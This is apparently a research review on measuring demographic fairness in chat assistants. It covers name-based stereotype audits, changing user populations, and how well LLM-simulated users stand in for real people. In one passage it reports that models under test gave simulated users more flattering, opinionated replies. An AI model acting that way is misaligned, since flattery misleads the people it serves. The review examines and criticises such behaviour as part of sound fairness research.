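For GPT-4o mini, the model the researchers studied most closely, the average rate of harmful gender stereotypes was roughly 0.2% or less in every domain. Rates were highest in story writing and for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had rates of up to about 2%. Low average rates can still matter in a product with hundreds of millions of users, particularly if the harm is concentrated in a few tasks.

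The researchers found no significant difference in the quality of GPT-4o mini's replies to 100,000 requests. The gender gaps were below 0.1% and the largest racial gap was 0.15%. But GPT-4o also graded quality, and the human checks covered only stereotypes and features of style. A small systematic error in GPT-4o's quality grades could hide or create gaps of this size.

They also compared four models before and after reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which developers reward a model for good answers. Across 19 tasks, the rate of harmful stereotypes in the finished models was about a fifth of the earlier rate (slope 0.21, 95% interval 0.17 to 0.24). The slope ranged from 0.08 for GPT-4o mini to 0.37 for GPT-4 Turbo. Other safety measures may have contributed to the drop.

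Some of the improvement may reflect better answers. When asked "What is 44:4", the unfinished GPT-4o mini gave Melissa an irrelevant answer about adults and infants, and Anthony one about chromosomes and genetic algorithms. The finished model gave both the correct answer, 11. A correct answer to an arithmetic question leaves little room for stereotypes, but stories have no single right answer, so accuracy doesn't help with them.

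Like other name-based audits, the method misses gaps that come from people's own wording or topics, as the researchers acknowledge. Profiles that stated "I'm a woman" produced lower stereotype ratings than women's names did, but the earlier comparison of cues found far more differences with explicit statements than with names. The results may not conflict, because this study counts harmful stereotypes and the earlier one counts any change in an answer.

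### What OpenAI reports for later models

OpenAI now publishes a smaller version of this test in its system cards. A user gives a typically male or female name and then makes a request such as "Write a fairytale". GPT-4o still grades the replies. This keeps the measure consistent but relies on human checks from 2024. The test has just over 600 prompts and covers only gender.

OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 reports scores of 0.0128 for GPT-5.1, 0.0100 for GPT-5.2, 0.0088 for GPT-5.4 and 0.0112 for GPT-5.5, where lower is better. GPT-5.5's score lies within the confidence intervals of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so the figures don't show steady progress. The later card for GPT-5.6 describes the same test but presents its results only in a chart.

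OpenAI estimates these scores for ordinary use from prompts on which GPT-4o mini showed high rates of bias. It divides each result by 10 because it considers the prompts about ten times as difficult as normal traffic, so GPT-5.5 scored about 0.11 before this division. Because the prompts were chosen using GPT-4o mini, the factor of ten may not suit a model that fails on different requests, and the test could miss a new bias that GPT-4o mini didn't have. GPT-5.5's 1.1% is also not comparable with GPT-4o mini's earlier 0.2%, because the prompts and the way the model learns the name have changed.

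### A user population that keeps changing

A result from 2024, however accurate, describes only that year's requests. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 study by Chatterji and colleagues, drew on 1.58 million messages sent between May 2024 and July 2025, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*. The messages came from logged-in adults on consumer plans. The researchers inferred gender from first names and used self-reported ages.

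The table combines figures from that study with later data. The shares of users by name are from OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. Belshaw (*Asking, Doing, or Expressing?*) quotes the change in non-work use, and Quartz reports the fall in technical help. The message shares by name are less reliable because they come from a copy of OpenAI's monthly data made by the marketing company Thrive Agency, but OpenAI also puts the share for early 2026 at over half.

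| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Users with typically feminine names | 37% (January 2024) | 52% (July 2025) |
| Messages from users with typically feminine names | 49.3% (April 2025) | 53.5% (March 2026) |
| Messages unrelated to work | 53% (June 2024) | 73% (June 2025) |
| Messages asking for technical help | 12% (July 2024) | about 5% (July 2025) |

Work-related messages nearly tripled between June 2024 and June 2025, even though their share fell from 47% to 27%, because total use grew about fivefold. Some technical work may also have moved to products these figures leave out. OpenAI's 2026 update, for example, excludes its coding tool Codex and its business plans.

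Global averages hide large differences between countries. In OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*, users with typically feminine names send considerably more messages than those with typically masculine names in Brazil and Poland, while the opposite holds in Pakistan and Bangladesh. OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* reports that men still outnumber women among Indian users, judging by names, and that people aged 18 to 24 send the largest share of messages. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) found that adults under 26 sent nearly half of all adult messages and that growth was faster in lower-income countries.

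These changes make older samples unrepresentative in different ways. A collection from early 2023 probably has too many men. PRISM's gender mix still matches current users, but its countries and topics don't. OpenAI's fairness study used requests from 2024 or earlier, before much of the shift away from work-related use. Because stereotyping in that study varied so much by task, the overall rate could be out of date even for a model that hasn't changed.

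Weighting an old sample to match today's gender mix only partly corrects for the sample's age, because the women who used ChatGPT in early 2023 were early adopters and may write and ask questions differently from women who started in 2025.

### Missing demographics and the cost of asking

OpenAI says it does not collect users' gender, and it estimates gender from their names. The estimates exclude people whose names are not typically masculine or feminine, and countries where OpenAI can't classify at least half of active users' names. Non-binary people therefore can't appear as a group, and people from cultures where names reveal little about gender are likely to be underrepresented.

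Guessing gender from names distorts comparisons more when the groups are unequal in size. Suppose the company with 9,500 conversations from men and 500 from women guesses gender from names and is wrong for 2% of each group. It would label 490 of the women's conversations correctly, but it would also label 190 of the men's as women's. More than a quarter of the conversations labeled as women's would then come from men, and any measured difference between the groups would be about 72% of its true size. With 5,000 conversations from each group and the same error rate, the measured difference would be 96% of its true size.

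Logs have the advantage of being current. OpenAI's public data page already includes the third quarter of 2026, and a provider can test a new model on last week's requests. But outsiders can download only summary figures, and Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that nobody else can directly reproduce their results on private chats. Logs are probably the better source for studying how a model reacts to a name, but finding out whether groups receive equally good help requires asking users who they are.

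Recruiting people for a simple comparison need not be expensive. Detecting a 5-point gap between two groups would take 1,570 people per group. At HUMAINE's rates, recruiting them would cost about £7,000 for one model, before platform fees and grading. A large provider could afford this for every major release. Covering many groups, countries and languages would cost far more, and the conversations would start to become outdated as soon as the next model came out.

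People could also donate their existing chat histories and answer a few questions about themselves. This would combine natural use with reported demographics, but people who agree to share private conversations may not be typical. These samples also tend to be small. With 300 people, as in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, the smallest detectable difference between equal groups of women and men would be about 16 percentage points for an outcome recorded once per person. Researchers can also invite earlier participants back, as they have done with some of PRISM's. This preserves the demographic information, but not the original mix of ages and habits.

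## Simulated users checked against real people

A simulated user is a language model that researchers instruct to play a person, often with a stated demographic profile. Simulated users seem to solve the problems of dataset age and demographic imbalance together. A company can have 1,570 simulated women and 1,570 simulated men talk to the assistant it released yesterday, then repeat the exercise for the next version at little cost.

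Results from simulated users apply to real people only if, in every group, the assistant does about as well with the simulated users as with the people they represent. Suppose an assistant solves 50% of men's problems and 40% of women's, but the simulated men and women all write like the men. The assistant will then solve about half of the problems in both simulated groups, and the company will wrongly report equal treatment. Simulating more users would make the estimates more precise but would not correct this error.

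### Retail tasks with people in four countries

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with real ones on τ-Bench, which tests how an AI agent handles customer service for a shop. In one task, a customer wants to exchange a keyboard for a similar one with clicky switches. The agent succeeds if it leaves the shop's database in the correct state and gives the customer all the required information.

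τ-Bench normally uses a simulated customer. Seshadri and colleagues gave the same instructions to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 people in most groups. Each person completed four of 18 tasks with GPT-4o as the agent. The US participants were white people who said they mostly used Standard American English (SAE) and Black people who said they mostly used African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Everyone's tasks came from the same pool, which largely prevents confounding by topic.

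| Group | Tasks completed successfully | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| SAE speakers, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| SAE, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| SAE, 35–54 | 52.2% | 11.3 |
| SAE, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| AAVE speakers, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| AAVE, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| AAVE, 35–54 | 39.9% | 21.6 |
| AAVE, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
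| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The 11-point gap between SAE and AAVE speakers remained significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The earlier formula gives a 95% interval of about 5 to 18 points, or slightly wider if each person's four results are correlated.

The cause of the gap is less clear. All the AAVE speakers were Black and all the SAE speakers were white, so the study can't separate the effect of dialect from that of race. Message length and politeness don't explain the gap, since both were about the same in the two groups. The agent more often took the right action with the wrong details for AAVE speakers (39% of tasks, compared with 25% for SAE speakers). But when the researchers read 45 failed conversations with real people, drawn from the whole study, they attributed 62% of the failures to the user alone and 24%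 to the agent alone. Some of the gap could therefore come from how participants carried out the made-up tasks.

Seshadri and colleagues also conclude that the disparity grows significantly with age, from 8 points among the youngest adults to 19 among the oldest. However, they could recruit only 22 AAVE speakers aged 55 or over. Their tests show a gap within the older groups but don't show that it widens from one age group to the next. By a rough calculation, the increase of about 10 points has a margin of error of plus or minus 17 points.

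The differences between countries were not significant, but with about 160 conversations per country, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 16 points or more. It therefore can't show that the agent served young people in the four countries equally well.

The agent is also old. Seshadri and colleagues used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o because it predates τ-Bench and so can't have seen the tasks in training. They didn't test other agents, so the gap may be larger or smaller for current ones.

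### What the calibration error measures

The calibration error in the table shows how far the agent's results with people were from its results with simulated users. The researchers first ran each task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then chose three tasks at each of six levels of success: 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. The error is

Σ wᵢ × |hᵢ − sᵢ|

where sᵢ is the success rate with simulated users at level i, hᵢ is the success rate with people, and wᵢ is the share of people's conversations at that level.

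At the 60% level, agents succeeded with US participants 39.0% of the time, a gap of 21 points. Each level supplied about a sixth of the conversations, so this gap adds about 3.5 points to the total of 15.1 for all US participants. At the 0% level, agents succeeded 30.8% of the time, which adds another 5.1 points.

Because the formula uses absolute values, errors in opposite directions don't cancel. The average success rates were fairly close, at 50% with simulated users and 45% with US participants, but between the 0% and 60% levels, the simulated rate rose by 60 points and the real rate by only 8. The simulation therefore poorly predicted which of these tasks people would find difficult.

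Part of the error comes from the way the researchers chose the tasks. If the agent would solve a task 30% of the time with simulated users, it still has a 17% chance of failing five times in a row, which would put the task in the 0% level. Even a second set of simulated runs would probably not reproduce the six levels exactly. This inflates the error for every group, so it doesn't explain why the error was higher for AAVE speakers (20.3) than for SAE speakers (11.7).

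The difference in calibration error mostly restates the gap in success rates and is not a second, independent disparity. The study compared every group with the same simulated customer, who succeeded on average 50% of the time. AAVE speakers' average was 10.6 points lower, so their calibration error had to be at least about 10.6 points. SAE speakers' average was almost exactly 50%. The study still shows clearly that one generic simulated user represents these groups unequally.

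Small groups also have larger calibration errors by chance. Even a perfectly accurate simulation of 40 people with four tasks each would show an error of about 5 points from random variation. The errors for India, Kenya and Nigeria range from 15.6 to 18.9 points, so they are too close together to rank the countries.

### Changing the simulated user

The choice of simulator affected the agent's score too. Seshadri and colleagues ran all 115 retail tasks three times with GPT-4o as the agent and each of four models as the customer. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. With only three runs each, the 95% interval for this 9-point difference is roughly 1 to 17 points. The newer model may be better at following the customer's instructions, or it may have seen the tasks during training. Either way, a company that upgraded its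 simulator between two audits could mistake the resulting change in score for an improvement in its assistant.

The simulated customers were also too polite. They used words such as "please" and "thank you" in 39% of their messages, compared with 20% for people. When the researchers told the simulator to limit this, the calibration error fell by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers but rose by 2.4 for SAE speakers. The change also lowered average simulated success from 50.0% to 46.7%, which is closer to the average for AAVE speakers and further from the average for SAE speakers. This drop, rather than more realistic manners, may explain both shifts in calibration error.

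Eleven of the 18 tasks changed level under the new instruction, which the researchers take as a sign that difficulty estimates are sensitive to the prompt. But chance could explain most of these changes, because a task with a true success rate of 50% would land on a different level about three times in four if the researchers repeated the five runs with the same instruction.

Giving the simulated customer a typical name and a city in India, Kenya or Nigeria lowered the calibration error by 7.9 points for Indian participants, raised it by 8.6 for Kenyans and barely changed it for Nigerians. In all three countries, agents still succeeded more often with the simulated customers than with people, by 4 to 9 points. Simulating equal numbers of Indians and Kenyans this way would not make the simulation equally accurate for both groups.

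### PRISM's participants two years later

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared simulation with people's own judgments over a wider range of topics in *PRISM-X*. In September 2025, they invited PRISM's 1,500 original participants back, and 530 took part. The follow-up also shows how much the same people had changed since 2023.

The share of participants who used language models daily rose from 5% to 32%, and the share who had never used one fell from 19% to 2%. Their stated preferences about AI changed much less. When shown the statement they had written in 2023 about how AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. People may be inclined to agree with their own words, and 47% edited the statement when given the chance, though usually only a little. The only theme that became significantly more common was a wish for personalised guidance, which rose from 42%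 to 50%.

This fits Iacono's proposal that findings about people stay current longer than findings about products. The preferences participants stated in PRISM seem to have aged better than its record of how people use AI, although the evidence comes only from the participants who returned. The table compares some of the groups.

| Group | Participants in 2023 | Returned in 2025 | Share returning |
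|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–24 | 297 | 79 | 27% |
| Aged 55–64 | 197 | 96 | 49% |
| Women | 718 | 265 | 37% |
| Men | 757 | 260 | 34% |
| Non-binary people | 21 | 5 | 24% |
| White | 969 | 336 | 35% |
| Black | 122 | 50 | 41% |
| Asian | 95 | 29 | 31% |
| Middle Eastern or Arab | 14 | 1 | 7% |
| Muslim | 31 | 8 | 26% |

Kirk and colleagues describe the two samples as demographically similar, which is true for the large groups. Younger people were less likely to return, though some of the age difference may be due to participants moving into older brackets between the two dates. Groups that were already small became too small to analyse. For one yes-or-no outcome per person, the smallest detectable difference between Black and white participants rises from 13 to 21 percentage points, even though Black participants returned at a higher rate.

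### GPT-4o in their place

The returning participants each talked to four versions of the language model Llama, without knowing which was which, and ranked them. The first was unmodified. The second was trained further on the preferences of all PRISM participants, the third also learned from the individual's own ratings, and the fourth received a written description of the individual. GPT-4o then played each participant, using their demographic profile and what they had written about their values and preferences.

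Kirk and colleagues designed this experiment to test personalisation, or adapting a model to individual users. It does not test whether the models serve demographic groups equally well, and the main accuracy figures are averages over all participants. The results are still relevant to fairness because a simulated group is only as realistic as the individuals in it.

The simulation reproduced the overall ranking of the four models well. Model strengths estimated from the simulation correlated with those estimated from people at 0.98 when GPT-4o held its own conversations, and at 0.99 when it read the participants' real conversations. However, a high correlation is easy to get with only four models, and in the second case GPT-4o put the top two in the wrong order.

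It was much worse at predicting an individual's ranking. The table shows how often it put two models in the same order as the person did, which is estimated from the published rank correlations, and how often it picked the same favourite.

| Compared with the person's ranking | Pairs in the same order | Same favourite |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own ratings of the same conversations | about 79% | 68.8% |
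| GPT-4o after reading the person's conversations | about 61% | 40.1% |
| GPT-4o after holding its own conversations | about 56% | 32.3% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 25% |

People's ratings and rankings from the same session often disagreed, so their own consistency is a realistic upper limit on how well simulated users can match them. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it did only slightly better than chance. In the same experiment, the most popular model was people's favourite in 31.8% of trials after its first reply, so always choosing that model might have done about as well as the 32.3% in the table.

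GPT-4o's judgments also depended heavily on the order of the models. When it held its own conversations, it ranked the model listed first best in 45% of trials and the model listed last best in 7%. People showed only a slight preference for the model listed last. The researchers randomised the order, so this bias cancelled out in the overall ranking but still distorted individual judgments. A fairness test that always presented models in the same order would carry the bias into its overall results.

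The simulated users had less varied conversations than real people. They favoured general debates about remote work or basic income, while some current or politically sensitive topics, such as abortion and UK immigration, came up only in real people's conversations. On a scale from 1 to 10, an automatic grader rated real people's messages 7.3 for naturalness and the simulated messages 2.3. The simulated users also repeated their demographic details much more often than real people did.

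Simulated users' habit of stating their group membership matters for fairness tests because such statements change models' answers much more often than real conversations do, as the earlier comparison of cues found. A simulated user who keeps mentioning that she is a retired Muslim woman is therefore a poor substitute for a real one who asks her question without mentioning it.

The models under test also gave simulated users more opinionated and more flattering replies than they gave people. In conversations with people, flattery from the user led to more flattery from the model in the next turn, but in simulated conversations it led to less. An audit that uses simulated users to test whether an assistant flatters some groups more than others could therefore measure a pattern that occurs only in simulation.

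Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a common but fairly simple method, and that developers have since built more advanced simulators. They are releasing the simulated data paired with the human data, so others can check whether the simulation was less accurate for some groups.

### Whom a demographic profile helps

Companies would normally create a balanced set of simulated users by putting a profile such as "a Black woman with a college degree" into each prompt. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested such profiles in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*. They asked 23 open-weight models to rate, on a five-point scale, how offensive, polite or intimate short texts were, then compared the models' ratings with those of people from each group.

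Without a profile, the models matched white, college-educated people best. Adding profiles improved the match for 10 of 11 base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. Among the 12 instruction-tuned models, which are closer to the assistants people use, profiles improved the match for five, worsened it for five and made no difference for two.

For the instruction-tuned models, the profile improved the match for men and white people but worsened it for women, Asian people and especially Black people. The match worsened most for offensiveness ratings. With the profile of a Black woman, the similarity score fell by 0.087 on a scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to moving about 35% of the model's ratings one step further from those of Black women.

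Profiles also improved the match for people with a high school education and worsened it for people with graduate degrees, so the paper slightly oversimplifies when it says that profiles helped majority groups and harmed minority groups.

Stereotyping is the more convincing explanation. On a scale from 0 to 1, women's average offensiveness ratings were only 0.003 above the overall average, but giving the instruction-tuned models a woman's profile raised their ratings by 0.039. Black people's ratings were 0.052 above average, and a Black person's profile raised the models' ratings by 0.080. The models responded as if women were much more easily offended than other people, and they exaggerated a real difference for Black people. If simulated users with these profiles rated an assistant's replies, a difference between groups could come entirely from the simulator.

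Longer profiles don't necessarily help models match people's labels. In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) tried every combination of up to nine characteristics on five small open models and five tasks. They mostly scored agreement with people's labels on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When judging toxic comments, one Mistral model improved from 0.276 to 0.323 when its prompt stated the person's political affiliation and whether they were LGBTQ. But when judging politeness, four of the five models did best with no demographic information, and adding race lowered one model's score from 0.244 to 0.101.

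Kamruzzaman and colleagues conclude that agreement is usually highest when the prompt includes one to three characteristics and falls when it includes all of them. Their method exaggerates this fall because they report only the best combination of each size. With eight characteristics, there are 56 combinations of three but only one of all eight, so combinations of three have many more chances to produce a high score by luck. The number of chances can't explain why combinations of four often did worse than smaller ones, because there are 70 combinations of four. A company should still choose the characteristics before it sees the results, or select them using one group of people and test them on another.

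### Newer simulators

Most of these studies used models that are now old or small. *Necessary for What?* (Wang, Shan and Ku, November 2026) included GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Haiku 5.5. The models answered survey questions in place of real people and didn't hold conversations, so the results apply only indirectly to simulated users of an assistant.

Wang and colleagues gave a model 15 characteristics of each respondent and eight of the person's earlier answers, then had it predict the person's answers to other questions. On a survey about economic inequality, they identified 1,281 differences between groups that were statistically clear and at least 5 percentage points. The table shows how often several models reproduced, missed or reversed these differences. The last row shows the results for a standard statistical model trained on other people's answers to the same questions.

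| Model | Reproduced | Missed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.2% | 46.7% | 10.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 51.8% | 46.4% | 1.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 58.5% | 40.6% | 0.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60.2% | 38.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 36.2% | 63.0% | 0.8% |
| Statistical model | 82.2% | 17.8% | 0% |

GPT-6.1 Terra did better than GPT-4.1 and almost never reversed a difference, but it missed two in five. Haiku's figure is not directly comparable because the researchers asked it to state probabilities, while they read the other models' probabilities directly. The statistical model has an advantage because it uses, and requires, people's answers to the question it predicts. Its results show that the respondents' profiles and earlier answers contained much more information about group differences than the language models used.

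The median of the 11 open-weight models reproduced 76% of differences in circumstances, such as savings and debts, and 22% of differences in attitudes. Differences between religious groups were among those the models reproduced least accurately. Similarly, *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 earlier models on 20 datasets of human behaviour and found them weakest at simulating religious and ideological groups. The best of those models scored 40.8 on a scale where 0 is no better than treating every answer as equally likely and 100 is a perfect match.

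A model can reproduce known group differences without representing the individuals. Wang and colleagues gave models each respondent's earlier answers together with another person's demographic profile. The median open-weight model reproduced 36% of the group differences when they grouped the predictions by the profile in the prompt, but only 12% when they grouped the same predictions by the respondents' real characteristics. The models were mostly responding to the demographic profile, so matching a few well-known differences is weak evidence that a simulation works.

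Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, built simulated versions of its own survey respondents. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the simulated respondents estimated public opinion poorly and were especially inaccurate for Republicans and Black adults. A companion page, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), reports that they exaggerated the differences between groups, the opposite of the error Wang and colleagues found.

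The contrast may come from how researchers collect the answers. Suppose a model gives each woman a 60% chance of answering "yes" and each man a 45% chance. Averaging these probabilities, as Wang and colleagues did, gives a gap of 15 points. If each simulated person gives only the likelier answer, all the women say "yes" and all the men say "no", a gap of 100 points. Pew took one answer per respondent, a method that Wang and colleagues suggest can make a common attitude look nearly unanimous. Simulated users of a chat assistant also say one thing at a time, so exaggeration may be the greater risk for them.

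### Combining simulated users with real people

Seshadri and colleagues recommend testing with several simulators and checking the results against a diverse group of people where possible. To support a fairness claim, that check has to include every group the claim covers, because a simulation can work for SAE speakers but fail for AAVE speakers.

A company could recruit equal numbers of people from each group and give them all the same tasks to do with its current assistant. It would then create a simulated user for each participant and give it the same tasks. At least three simulators from different developers should generate these users' responses, and none should be the model under test. If one simulator shows an advantage for men and another shows an advantage for women, the simulation results are not usable.

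Two further checks would test whether the simulation can detect unfair treatment at all. The company could swap the profiles between simulated users, as Wang and colleagues did, to see whether the results depend only on the label. It could also introduce a known difference in treatment, for example by instructing a copy of the assistant to give shorter answers to messages in one dialect. If the simulated speakers of that dialect fare no worse, the simulation would probably miss a real problem of the same kind.

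Before seeing any results, the company would set a tolerance for the difference between simulated and real success rates. If the tolerance is 10 percentage points either way, the company would need about 215 people in a group for an accurate simulation to have an 80% chance of passing. If it is 5 points, the company would need about 860. These figures assume one conversation per person and a success rate near 50%. *Lost in Simulation* had about 40 people and 160 conversations in most groups, which is too few for either test.

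Even then, errors in two groups can add up. If the simulation is 10 points too optimistic for women and 10 points too pessimistic for men, it may pass the check for each group, but the simulated gap is wrong by 20 points. Confirming that a simulated gap is within 5 points of the real one takes about 1,700 people per group, as many as the company would need to test the assistant directly.

Simulation can reduce the number of people needed if it predicts individual results well. The company can use a large simulation for a first estimate and correct it by the average difference between the participants and their simulated counterparts. With the best weighting, this method multiplies the number of people needed by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between a person's result and the matched simulated result. A study that needs 1,570 people per group to detect a 5-point gap would need about 1,430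 if ρ is 0.3 and about 800 if ρ is 0.7. GPT-4o's weak predictions in PRISM-X suggest that a similar simulator would reduce the number only slightly.

Simulated users are more useful for deciding what to test with people. They can try thousands of tasks and identify the few where one group seems to do worse, and the company can then recruit people for those tasks. The company can also repeat a test with simulated users after each update, although simulated users that closely match people on one version of the assistant may not match them on the next. None of these studies has checked whether the match holds across versions of a chat assistant.

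The company should publish simulated results only for groups in which the simulation passed the check, and list the others as untested. This rule prevents false reassurance, but it could leave out the people most in need of an audit. In *Lost in Simulation*, the simulation was least accurate for AAVE speakers, who also had the lowest success rate. The money saved by simulating other groups should therefore go first towards recruiting more people from the groups in which the simulation failed.
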